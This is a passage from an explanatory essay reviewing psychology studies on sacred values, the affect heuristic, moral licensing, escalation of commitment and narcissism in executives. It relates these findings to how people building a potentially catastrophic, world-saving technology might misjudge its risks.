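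### Whether people with sacred values ignore numbers

The builder in the earlier race example had to compare a 20% chance of catastrophe with a 15% chance. That comparison matters little to someone who thinks one death is as bad as a thousand. Whether sacred values appear to make people this indifferent to quantity depends on how researchers ask the question.

The usual test involves a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save all 20 but wipe out 2 other species downstream. Participants say whether they would open it, and then give the largest number of downstream species they would sacrifice. An answer of 10 gives a score of 10/20, or 0.5, and refusing to sacrifice any gives 0. People with a protected value for fish species tend to score lower.

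People with protected values show more omission bias, meaning they prefer harm that results from doing nothing to an equal or smaller harm that they cause. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found this link in three experiments. This bias ought to make someone who holds human life sacred reluctant to launch a technology that might kill people, even to prevent more deaths. Builders would be cautious for the same reason, unless they see not building the technology as the violation of that value.

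Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 undergraduates the dam problem and two others like it. Half the students answered in the usual format, and those who held more of the three relevant protected values scored lower (a correlation of −0.57). The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would open the dam if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species downstream. In this group, students with more protected values scored higher (a correlation of 0.38) because they would still act when doing so caused more harm.

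Bartels and Medin think the two formats direct attention to different things. Asking for a single limit makes people think about whether they should do any harm at all. A series of rising numbers suggests that some trade is coming, so people weigh the gains against the losses. Bartels and Medin compare this to selling a family heirloom. The owner may be unwilling to sell it at any price, but once she has decided to sell, her respect for it is a reason to hold out for the best offer.

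The reversal is uncertain for two reasons. Only about 37 students answered in each format, and the 95% confidence interval for the positive correlation runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.63. The scoring is also ambiguous, because a student who says yes even at 18 species gets the top score for sensitivity to consequences. That student may have noticed that 18 is fewer than 20, or may have decided to save the threatened fish however many other species died. Bartels and Medin acknowledge this problem in a footnote and credit Baron with pointing it out. Asking students whether they would open the dam if it killed 22 species would have distinguished these two motives.

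Another problem was about saving human lives. A convoy of food trucks is heading for a refugee camp, and diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people but let 100 die in the first. The results pointed the same way as in the fish problem but were not statistically reliable. So many students held human life sacred that there were too few others to compare them with.

If the reversal is real, a builder whose sacred value is saving lives might say no when asked whether anyone may gamble with human survival, but yes when asked whether she would accept a 15% risk to avert a 20% one. Neither answer would show whether she has misjudged the danger or reliably predict what she would do. In related work, Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected how they rated a harmful decision on its own, but when they rated two decisions side by side, the total amount of harm mattered instead.

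Sacred values are also less absolute than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked 49 people to imagine approving a new type of genetically engineered wheat. For a given harm, some insisted that the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm at all, or was unacceptable even then. Yet when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved the wheat in 43% of the cases where they took this position. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it in 7.5%.

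People did not give up their protected values every time they were challenged. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 50 students could think of a counterexample to about half of their protected values but withdrew only about 10% of them. People were more willing to give way when the probability of harm was small enough, so their estimate of that probability matters a great deal. A person who would never knowingly endanger humanity may still take a risk if the danger seems remote enough, and her moral views may influence how remote it seems.

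### Moral judgment and factual estimates

People's moral and factual beliefs tend to line up, although someone can believe without contradiction that the death penalty deters murder and is still wrong. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good they expected it to do. This held for invented dilemmas, such as versions of the trolley problem in which killing one person saves several others, and for real controversies such as capital punishment.

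Factual beliefs could instead influence moral ones, since people who doubt that executions deter anyone might oppose them for that reason. Liu and Ditto tried to rule this out by having people read essays about whether capital punishment was right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't mention its costs or benefits, but they changed readers' beliefs about both. In the study of real controversies, moral and factual beliefs matched more closely among people who had stronger moral convictions and among those who considered themselves well informed. People who build a technology because they think it will save the world presumably fit both descriptions.

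A cleaner test holds the danger constant and varies only the morality. In the six studies of *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) varied the reason a parent was away from a child for a while and asked participants to estimate how much danger the child was in. Participants gave the highest estimates when the parent had gone to meet a lover and the lowest when the parent had been kept away unintentionally. Estimates for parents who had gone to work or to volunteer for a charity fell in between.

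If anything, the true order should be the reverse. Newsday's *Where are their parents?* points out that a parent who leaves on purpose can first go over the safety rules and make sure the child has a phone. The study therefore resembles the earlier example of an engineer whose estimate for a dam wall changes when only the town below it changes.

UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) reports that stating a moral judgment about the mother made participants inflate the danger even more. Thomas and colleagues had expected the opposite, because participants might have been giving danger ratings they didn't believe when they had no other way to condemn her.

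Disapproval raised the risk estimates in these studies, but there is no sign that admiration lowered them. The estimate was higher when a parent left to help a charity than when the parent had no choice. The findings therefore apply better to a builder's view of a rival than to her view of her own project. If she thinks the rival is greedy or reckless, her disapproval may raise her 20% estimate for the rival building alone. However, a parent's love life has no bearing on a child's safety, while a rival's recklessness does add danger, so a fair test would vary something about the rival that is unrelated to safety.

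People don't necessarily regard this kind of thinking as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. Members of a group with a shared mission may feel a similar duty to think well of the group. If so, they would see their confidence as loyalty, and advice to be more objective wouldn't address that.

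### Large benefits and small risks

Believing that a technology has enormous benefits can make a person think it is less dangerous, even without any moral argument. The best-known explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something's particular qualities by their overall feeling about it.

A person who feels neutral about nuclear power might read that it could supply almost unlimited electricity without imported oil, and start to like it. If she were then asked how risky it is, she would rely on her feeling, because going through the accident records would be slow. Since that feeling has just improved, she would rate the risk lower than she would have before, even though she has learned nothing about reactor safety.

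Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to explain why people who rate a technology as more beneficial usually rate it as less risky. In reality, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because society tends to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. If people rely on a feeling to judge both, the pattern should be stronger when they have no time to think.

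Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Some students had about five seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked. Students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk in it, especially under time pressure. The average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with time pressure and close to zero without it. People normally write risk assessments without such time pressure, so the weaker correlations in the unhurried group are mildly reassuring about those assessments.

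A second experiment tested whether new information about benefits changes judgments of risk. In it, 213 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each and rated them again. The texts described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks, depending on the group. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't discuss benefits.

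Individual students were less predictable than these averages. When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts and a plan registered in advance. The most useful results are the changes in people's ratings of the quality, risk or benefit, that a text did not mention.

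| Text | Rating it left out | Predicted change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | Up | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. Reading about large benefits made a technology seem safer, but reading about small benefits didn't make it seem more dangerous. The two groups who read about benefits differed by only about half a point (0.62 − 0.14 = 0.48). Efendic and colleagues also report correlations of −0.87 and −0.84 between changes in risk and changes in benefit. These look much stronger, but they come from 12 group results in each country, and averaging over hundreds of people hides most of the variation between individuals.

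Neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues say that a less emotional explanation remains possible. For instance, people might answer a question about risk by giving the risk that is left after subtracting the benefit. Part of the shift may also be reasonable. The text on the benefits of nuclear power mentioned that it already supplied much of America's electricity, and a reader could fairly infer that something so widely used isn't extremely dangerous, though nobody could infer this about a technology that hasn't been built yet.

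### From a short text to a life's work

These results suggest that someone convinced a technology will save humanity could make two errors. The large benefit she expects would make her own project look safer than it is, and her disapproval of a rival would make the rival's project look more dangerous. In the race example, both errors favor joining the race, and she could make them without caring any less about human life.

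Nobody knows how large the errors would be. A change of 0.62 on a ten-point scale can't be converted into a specific change in probability. It could be as serious as mistaking a yearly extinction risk of 2% for 1% in Jones's model, or too small to affect any decision. The benefits in the experiments were also tiny compared with saving humanity, and it is unknown whether the effect keeps growing with the size of the benefit or levels off.

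Most of the participants were students or members of the public, and many were rating technologies they knew little about. Specialists have accident data and failure analyses, so they should rely less on a general feeling. But Liu and Ditto found that moral and factual beliefs matched most closely in people who thought they knew the subject well. Knowledge might make specialists less prone to the error, or it might help them find better arguments for it.

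The ratings also had no consequences. Someone who must sign off on a real test might check the evidence more carefully, although the students in Nairobi worked harder for a month's income and still made most of the same mistakes. Time could also matter, because participants gave their second ratings right after reading a text, whereas someone who holds a conviction for years has many chances to run into contrary evidence and to explain it away. People also aren't randomly assigned to careers. They may choose to work on a technology because they already think it is safe, so a builder's low risk estimate doesn't show that the mission caused it.

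Under the affect heuristic, a person who relies on a general good feeling about a technology should rate its benefits high and its risks low. A builder who sincerely believes that a technology could save everyone or kill everyone doesn't fit this pattern, and must be basing at least one of those estimates on something else.

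## Experiments on moral licensing and on persisting with a good cause

A builder could judge the danger of her project accurately and still run it carelessly because she thinks of herself as one of the good people. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, called moral licensing, in which people behave less well after doing good. Licensing experiments measure conduct, such as cheating or bias in hiring, rather than estimates of danger, so they bear less directly on risk judgment. In the race example, if a sense of virtue makes the builder's team less careful and she doesn't notice, her 15% estimate of the risk from joining is too low.

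### Choosing the star applicant

The psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller started this line of research in 2001. In one of their experiments, Princeton students picked one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant stood out, with the best grades and a degree from the most prestigious college. For some students this applicant was a white woman, for some a Black man and for some a white man. The other four were always white men. Most students chose the standout applicant, and those who chose the woman or the Black man had given some evidence that they weren't prejudiced.

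The students then considered another vacancy. Some imagined running a cement company that needed someone to haggle with building contractors, and said whether the job suited men or women better. Others imagined being the police chief of a small, historically all-white town whose officers told racist jokes, and said whether the job suited one ethnicity better. Students whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further than other students toward hiring a man or a white person, respectively, for the second job. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44). If one student were picked at random from each group, the one whose star applicant had been a woman or a Black man would show the stronger preference about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

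There are two main explanations for such a result. One is that the students have proved to themselves that they are fair, so a questionable choice no longer threatens their self-image. The other is that they have proved it to somebody else, who will now judge them less harshly. Researchers also disagree about how a good deed has this effect. It could earn credit that offsets a later misdeed, or it could change how the later act looks, so that preferring a man for the cement job seems like realism about the building trade instead of sexism. A safety shortcut could likewise look more reasonable if it came from a team known for caution.

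An older tradition in psychology predicts the opposite. People dislike acting against their self-image, so someone who has done good should keep doing good. Psychologists call this moral consistency. If it is the stronger tendency, a person who sees herself as humanity's protector should become more careful.

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the job experiment with 932 American adults online. Reviewers approved the plan before data collection began, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient results. The study found no licensing effect. For the police job, the effect was close to zero (d between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants were counted). For the cement job, the effect was reversed (d between −0.38 and −0.50). People who had seen a woman as the star applicant favored men less afterward, as moral consistency would predict.

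Without any credential, the new participants favored men for the cement job more than the Princeton students had. This counts against the idea that Americans had become less prejudiced since 2001 and had no bias left to license. Xiao and colleagues pass on a reviewer's suggestion that students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing the best applicant despite her sex, while people today may worry that they seem to be choosing her because of it, and then insist that sex shouldn't matter. There are no data to test this.

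Another of Monin and Miller's experiments has replicated a little better. Participants first judged statements that were either blatantly or only mildly sexist, and then considered the cement job. Men who had the chance to reject the blatant statements favored men for the job much more than men who judged the mild ones (d = 0.87), while women's answers barely differed between the two conditions (d = 0.10). A later replication by many laboratories found a small effect in both sexes (d = 0.14).

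### How the average effect shrank

The first meta-analysis of licensing, which pooled the experiments available by 2015, found an average effect of d = 0.31. That is modest but would matter if it applied to everyone with a good cause. However, journals prefer positive results, so pooling published studies tends to exaggerate effects. In 2019 Kuper and Bott corrected for this in two ways. The first method, which models how a study's result affects its chance of publication, gave d = 0.18. The second, which uses the tendency of small studies to report larger effects to estimate what a very large study would find, gave d = −0.05. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.16, so it can't distinguish a little licensing from a little consistency.

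Most of the original experiments were also too small. Xiao and colleagues cite an average of about 131 people per result. If the true effect were 0.31, a study of that size with two equal groups would detect it only about 42% of the time. Since the published studies mostly report successes, many failures probably went unreported.

The largest collection so far shows the same problem. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) gathered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, and asked researchers for unpublished work. The average effect was 0.26 in the published results and 0.02 in the unpublished ones, measured in Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. After they corrected for publication bias, the overall average was slightly below zero.

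### When somebody is watching

Rotella and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether moral licensing depends on an audience. The effect should fade when people are alone if it works through reputation, but an audience shouldn't matter much if it works through self-image. Coders therefore sorted the experiments by how visible the participants' choices were.

| Who could see the participants' choices | Results | People | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
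|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| The experimenter or someone else saw them | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The pattern fits the reputation account well. It may also explain some of the failed replications, because psychologists have moved many experiments online, where participants sit alone. Before correction, the average effect was 0.30 in experiments done in person and 0.09 in those done online.

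The figure of 0.51 is much less certain than the near-zero figures. It comes from 11 results with about 50 people each, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The data were about nine times as probable if licensing under observation exists as if it doesn't, but in one of six reanalyses with different starting assumptions, the evidence slightly favored no effect. Eleven small studies also give little information about publication bias, so the correction may have removed too little. Because nobody randomly assigned which experiments had an audience, those that did could differ in other ways, so Rotella and colleagues call for large experiments that vary observation directly.

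Xiao and colleagues also tested in their own data whether people who said they cared a lot about their reputation gained more from a moral credential, as they should if the reputation account is right. They didn't. This is weak evidence against the account, because caring about reputation in general is different from being watched, and nobody was watching these participants.

Someone who announces a plan to save humanity does so in public and may earn a good reputation for it. Rotella and colleagues speculate that a good reputation is harder to earn than to keep, so people who have one can do slightly less afterward without losing it. They expect only small lapses, not serious ones such as stealing a car after giving to charity. If this reputation account is right, licensing should appear in conduct that admirers see, but not in a private estimate of how dangerous a project is.

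The laboratory audience probably differs from a public one. Participants and observers were mostly strangers, whereas a well-known company has critics who remember its promises and look for lapses, so its reputation may be hard to keep. People also judge someone less harshly once that person has a good reputation, so an investor or regulator might accept a less thorough safety test from a company known for its good intentions. The company could then take more risk without anyone inside it misjudging the danger.

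Moral licensing may not require an actual good deed, which matters here because a would-be rescuer usually hasn't rescued anybody yet. In five of the results that Rotella and colleagues collected, from 553 people, participants had only stated an intention to do good. The licensing effect averaged 0.53 in these results, compared with 0.26 for actual good behavior. These figures aren't corrected for publication bias, the interval for intentions runs from 0.13 to 0.92, and the differences between methods could be due to chance. But the results don't suggest that stating an intention has a weaker licensing effect than doing good.

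### Charitable employers and dishonest workers

Employees of a company with a good mission are in a slightly different position from the students, because the good deeds are mostly the company's. Economists have tested how this affects employees' honesty by hiring people for real jobs without telling them they were in an experiment.

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 people and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. The work was transcribing images, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The employer paid part of the wages in advance, which tempted workers to do nothing or to report that an image was unreadable. Workers who heard about the giving were 24% more likely to shirk their main duties. This is a relative increase, so if 20 workers in 100 would have shirked anyway, about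 25 would do so after hearing about it.

The wording of the message may have mattered a great deal. In the 2017 draft by List and Momeni, which reported 20% more shirking among more than 3,000 workers, one message said that the firm gave money to UNICEF's education programs, and another said that it did so on behalf of all the workers who helped with the project. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports that only the second message, which gave workers a share of the credit, had a statistically significant effect. Telling engineers that they personally are saving humanity is closer to that message than to an ordinary notice about corporate donations.

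Burbano and Chiles got the opposite result in their own experiment. They hired 697 people online to call five numbers with a survey for an eyeglasses company and leave a voicemail if nobody answered. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a poor country for every pair it sold. The others read that customers got a second pair free. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned all five numbers and made sure nobody picked up, so any report of a conversation was a lie. More than 60% of the workers lied at least once. Some invented detailed survey answers, such as one from a parent who wouldn't pay much for frames because children break them.

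Workers who heard about the donated glasses falsely reported 0.65 fewer voicemails out of five, about the same reduction as signing an honesty pledge produced (0.54). But the donations made no difference to the bolder lie of making up a customer's answers to claim a bonus. Workers who said they volunteered for charities lied more than others. This looks like licensing by their own good deeds, though people who lie to an employer may also lie about volunteering.

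In a survey, Burbano and Chiles asked about 200 full-time employees how they would behave in a job like this. The donations lowered the stated likelihood of lying by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale among those who agreed that the employer was doing good, but raised it by 1.2 points among those who didn't. The employees rated the employer after answering the questions on lying, so their cynicism may partly have been an excuse for their answers. But a grand mission could plausibly make conduct worse among staff who don't believe in it.

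A larger experiment had a similar result. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, analyzed 3,907 jobs in which workers copied information into five websites and could earn bonuses for telephone calls. Without any message, 10.7% of workers claimed a bonus fraudulently. The share was 8.7% if the employer said that it gave 5% of its profits to the community and the environment, and 7.6% if it said that it valued honesty and fairness. Warning workers that someone would check 5% of the jobs lowered the share to 6.9%, and adding a message about values to this warning had little further effect. In follow-up questions, workers who received the warning were less likely to say that the employer trusted its workers (72% against 78%). Burbano and Chiles suspect that this loss of trust is why the messages stopped helping.

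So an employer's good works made workers less honest in one set of experiments and somewhat more honest in another. The difference in wording is a reasonable explanation, but no experiment has tested both messages in both jobs. All the experiments used short-term online workers, who have little attachment to any employer.

They share a further limit that matters more here. The workers were cheating the company, which an employee who shares its goals has an obvious reason not to do. But she may have more reason than others to hide a fault that would delay the project. Burbano and Chiles deliberately left out misconduct that benefits the employer, the kind that would most tempt a committed team.

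### When the work feels important

The draft manuscript *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?* proposes that employees' response to their employer's good deeds depends on whether they find their work meaningful. Those who do should want to do more good themselves (consistency), while those who don't should feel that the employer has already done their share (licensing). Unlike someone paid $1.50 to copy text into websites, people who join a project to save humanity presumably find their work meaningful.

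One of its three studies tested this in an experiment with 240 people who did small jobs through Amazon's online marketplace. Half of them read about Amazon's environmental and charitable work, and the other half read about its success as a retailer. Each also read one of two stories about the marketplace: a researcher's account of how the workers' answers had led to discoveries that improved people's lives, or a worker's account of earning extra money there. Participants then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to a housing charity.

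After the researcher's story, people who had read about Amazon's good works offered more ($16.29 on average, against $11.26), a statistically significant increase. After the worker's story, they offered less ($11.40, against $13.83), but that decrease could easily have been chance, as could the corresponding decreases in the other two studies, which surveyed employees. Licensing is statistically significant only in the draft's pooled analysis of all three studies, and then barely. Among people with little sense of meaning, the pooled correlation between working for a responsible organization and helping others is −0.084, and the upper end of its 95% interval is −0.001. Among people with a strong sense of meaning, the correlation is 0.128, with an interval from 0.043 to 0.201.

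*When corporate social responsibility motivates employee citizenship behavior* (Ong, Mayer and colleagues, 2018), which seems to be the later, published version of this work, doesn't make the licensing claim. In its three surveys, the link between a company's social responsibility and employees helping their colleagues was stronger among employees who thought their jobs mattered to other people. The idea that meaningless work leads to licensing is therefore speculative. The idea that meaningful work goes with consistency has better support, though surveys can't rule out that helpful people choose responsible employers and important jobs.

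This is the most relevant evidence in the licensing literature for committed staff, and it is mildly encouraging. It gives no reason to expect that a sense of mission leads them to cheat. But the studies measured donations, volunteering and help for coworkers, such as covering for someone who has been away, not care about hazards. Helping an overworked colleague finish a test on time and telling her that the test was inadequate are both kind, but only the second makes the project safer, and it may feel less loyal.

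What people do to stay consistent also depends on how they see themselves. An engineer who sees herself as someone who prevents accidents has a reason to stop a dangerous project, but if she sees herself as someone who will save humanity by finishing it, she has a reason to carry on.

### Staying with a failing good cause

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after signs that it is failing. In *Desire for a Positive Moral Self-regard Exacerbates Escalation of Commitment to Initiatives with Prosocial Aims* (2014), Rebecca Schaumberg and Scott Wiltermuth tested whether a good cause makes it worse. In three experiments, people put more into a failing project when its main aim was to help others in need than when it was to help themselves. The researchers attribute this to people's desire to see themselves as moral. Giving up on people in need can feel like a failure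 of character rather than just a bad investment.

This is the self-image explanation that did poorly in the licensing research, though here it predicts more devotion to the cause instead of less. It also resembles the account of overconfidence in which students felt surest of their exam answers when an error would have hurt their self-image. If quitting would make a person think less of herself, she has a motive to believe the project can still succeed. A sacred value could have a similar effect by making it seem shameful even to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

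Persisting with a failing project can be the right decision. Suppose someone has spent $9 million developing a drug and needs another $3 million to finish, but a disappointing trial has cut the chance of success to 5%. If success would earn the owner $40 million, the expected return is $2 million, less than the remaining cost, and the owner should stop. A charity should continue if success would bring patients benefits worth $100 million, because the expected benefit is then $5 million. The $9 million is gone either way and shouldn't affect the decision. Someone who persists longer for the patients may therefore be judging the odds correctly and valuing the result more. Another person might know that the odds are terrible and continue out of loyalty, which would be a poor decision made with an accurate view of the risk.

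The calculation changes when a project can do great harm, because a bad test result may mean a higher chance of disaster as well as a lower chance of success. Imagine a vaccine program with a 10% chance of saving a million lives and a 4% chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, for an expected net gain of 60,000 lives. Then a test fails, and the revised chances are 5% and 8%. The program now has an expected net loss of 30,000 lives and should stop. Someone who looks only at the benefit still sees 50,000 expected lives saved, and may feel that stopping would be cowardly.

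As in the race example, raising the stakes on both sides from a million lives to a billion wouldn't change the right choice. But a thousand times as many people would seem to be waiting for rescue. If Schaumberg and Wiltermuth's explanation holds at that scale, quitting would be hardest for the people whose persistence could do the most damage. However, their experiments compared helping others with helping oneself, so the results don't show whether people find it harder to quit a good cause when it is meant to save more people.

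## Studies of grandiosity and power in individuals and executives

If Schaumberg and Wiltermuth are right, people stick with a good cause that is failing because they want to see themselves as moral. Some people go further and see themselves as exceptionally good, perhaps as the most caring person they know or the one who will end world poverty. Psychologists call this communal narcissism. Of the traits that personality researchers measure, it is the closest to believing that humanity needs you in particular. "Narcissism" here means a trait that everyone has to some degree, not a psychiatric disorder.

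### Expecting to solve world poverty

To build a questionnaire for the trait in *Communal Narcissism*, Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues (2012) asked 342 people online to list the grandiose thoughts they sometimes had about themselves. Of the 950 thoughts the researchers could clearly classify, 640 were about being clever, strong or successful, and 310 were about being kind, helpful or trustworthy. People who listed many thoughts of one kind didn't tend to list more or fewer of the other.

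In the second of their five studies, Gebauer and colleagues turned the boasts about kindness into 16 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Some are about everyday life, such as "I am an amazing listener." Others come close to claiming that one can save humanity, such as "I will be able to solve world poverty." People who agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. The average score was about 3.8, just below the middle of the scale, and scores were fairly stable over eight weeks (a correlation of 0.71).

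The standard questionnaire for ordinary narcissism covers leadership, ability and authority instead. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.27, so many people who score high on one don't score high on the other. But in the third study, both kinds of narcissist wanted much the same things. Communal narcissism correlated at 0.47 with a desire for power and 0.38 with a sense of entitlement. Gebauer and colleagues conclude that communal narcissists seek admiration and power by being, or seeming, good.

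Someone can score high on communal narcissism without being mistaken. A person about to finish a malaria vaccine could reasonably expect to become famous for improving people's lives. For the same reason, nobody can diagnose a public figure from a speech about saving the world. Gebauer and colleagues therefore needed checkable claims to show that communal narcissists exaggerate.

In the fourth study, they asked people how familiar they were with various charities, health organizations and similar topics, some of them invented, such as the "International Well-Being Fund". Communal narcissists claimed more familiarity with the invented items (correlations of 0.18 to 0.26 in three samples) but knew no more about the real ones. A newer questionnaire has separate statements that measure how much people credit themselves with making the world more just. Among 152 Polish students, those who agreed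 more with these statements also claimed to know more invented items of this kind (a correlation of 0.31). Among 154 Italian students, the correlation was only 0.03, so the exaggeration may not be universal.

The fifth study compared self-ratings with groupmates' ratings among 106 psychology students in Berlin who met in small groups about once a week. Students who scored higher for communal narcissism rated themselves as kinder and more conscientious, but their groupmates rated them lower on the same qualities, both 7 and 14 weeks after the self-ratings. However, the analysis considered both ratings together, so it shows that among students who rated themselves equally highly, those whose groupmates rated them lower were more narcissistic. This doesn't quite show that communal narcissists are less kind than the average person.

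Later work by Nehrlich and colleagues (2019) supports a milder conclusion. In two studies of about 1,000 people altogether, communal narcissists considered themselves more helpful than other people but were neither more nor less helpful in practice, while ordinary narcissists helped less.

If communal narcissists overrate their carefulness the way they overrate their kindness, a builder with this trait would set the 15% figure in the race example too low, even if she understood the technology perfectly. But listening to groupmates is a different skill from running a safe laboratory, and none of these studies asked participants to estimate a risk.

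Communal narcissists' good behavior may depend on how powerful they feel. In one experiment, they behaved less helpfully after an exercise that confirmed their sense of power than after one that threatened it. In another, confirming their power made them exaggerate their own kindness less. It is unclear whether the confirmation made them relax or the threat made them try harder. If the confirmation made them relax, how a rescuer behaves while seeking power would be a poor guide to how she behaves once she has it.

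### Betting on one's own answers

There is more direct evidence on confidence for ordinary narcissism. Campbell, Goodie and Foster (2004), in *Narcissism, Confidence, and Risk Attitude*, had students at the University of Georgia answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were of each answer. In two of the three studies, the students could then bet on their answers. A correct answer won 100 points, and a wrong one lost

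100 × c / (1 − c)

points, where c is the student's stated confidence. A student who was 80% sure therefore stood to lose 400 points. If she was right 80% of the time, such bets would break even, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. If she was right only 70% of the time, she would lose an average of 50 points per bet.

| Study | Students | Narcissism and overconfidence | Narcissism and bets accepted | Narcissism and points won |
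|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 0.28 | no betting | no betting |
| 2 | 97 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 607 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.17 |

The numbers in the last three columns are correlations. Narcissists were more confident than other students but no more accurate, and they lost more points. But the effect was much smaller in the largest study, and weighting the three studies by size gives a correlation with overconfidence of about 0.15, which would mean narcissism accounts for only about 2% of the differences in overconfidence between students. In the third study, narcissists were no more willing to bet than others (the correlation of 0.05 could easily be due to chance), so Campbell and colleagues advise caution about any link with risk taking.

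The rules also magnified the effect of small errors in confidence. Students lost 9,900 points for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence, and the average student finished more than 18,000 points down. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that in most real decisions, the line between a good bet and a bad one doesn't depend on how confident the person is.

The students in the third study also predicted how they would rank against others. Before betting, they gave themselves an average of 6.4 on a ten-point scale. After seeing their points, they rated their performance at 4.3 but expected to score 6.5 on a similar task. A project leader who admits that the last test went badly may therefore be as confident about the next one as she was before. Narcissists gave themselves higher ratings at all three stages.

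These results may not carry over to communal narcissists. In Gebauer's fourth study, communal narcissists claimed to recognize invented terms from physics or finance no more often than other people did. So they might exaggerate their goodness but still judge a technical question as well as anyone else.

### Judging chief executives from a distance

Chief executives rarely agree to fill in personality questionnaires, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick used public records. For *It's all about me* (2007), they scored 111 heads of American computer hardware and software companies on five signs of narcissism:

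- how prominent the executive's photograph was in the annual report
- how often the company's press releases named the executive
- how often the executive used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews
- how far the executive's cash pay exceeded that of the company's second-best-paid executive
- how far the executive's other pay, such as stock options, exceeded that person's

Five financial analysts rated 39 of the executives for narcissism, and their ratings closely matched the scores (a correlation of 0.82).

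Executives with higher scores preferred bold moves that attract attention, such as acquisitions, and their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses. On average, though, their companies performed no better or worse than others. Shareholders who own a hundred companies can accept that, because the wins offset the losses. The average is less reassuring for a technology that could kill everyone, because that risk can't be spread in the same way.

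Later tests cast doubt on the index. In one simulation, 601 people recruited online played a chief executive and chose their own photograph, pay and press releases. Their scores on a version of the index correlated at only 0.26 with the standard questionnaire, and were higher after the imaginary company had a good year. In a shorter version with 97 managing directors and chief executives in Germany, the correlation was 0.15, which could be due to chance, and scores were lower after the good year. A few choices in a simulation are a poor substitute for years of real conduct, but the results suggest that the size of a photograph can reflect the company's performance as well as its leader's character.

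Pavlína Honsová, Aleš Kubíček and Daniela Pauknerová combined 124 studies of narcissistic chief executives and found that the results depend heavily on how researchers measure narcissism. When executives described themselves, narcissism had a weak or negative link with company performance. When other people rated them, the link was slightly positive. Indirect measures gave mixed results. One such measure is the size of the executive's signature, as described in *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company* from Prague University of Economics and Business. The available data don't show whether narcissistic leaders help or harm their companies.

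Company performance is a poor test of risk judgment because it also reflects luck and other people's work. How executives respond to evidence about their own ability is more relevant. *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2011) measured risk taking by how much 152 executives spent on research, equipment and acquisitions, and by the prices that 131 executives paid for other companies. Executives generally took larger risks after signs that they were doing well. Highly narcissistic executives responded much less than others to their companies' results but were especially emboldened by media praise and awards.

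This finding would matter for people who build a technology to save humanity, because they can win praise for their intentions long before there are any results. But according to SMU, the Singapore university where two of the researchers work, Daniel Mack, Gokhan Ertug and colleagues found that narcissistic executives make more acquisitions after unusually good results, while the least narcissistic avoid them. So it isn't settled whether narcissistic executives respond to results less than others do, or just differently.

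Extraversion may explain part of the boldness attributed to grandiosity. In *The Acquisitive Nature of Extraverted CEOs*, Malhotra, Reus and colleagues analyzed the unscripted speech of 2,381 chief executives and found that extraverts made more and larger acquisitions. Narcissists also tend to be extraverted. In one of Gebauer's samples, extraversion had a correlation of 0.25 with communal narcissism and 0.39 with ordinary narcissism. Researchers who don't separate the two traits could therefore mistake the effects of extraversion for those of grandiosity.

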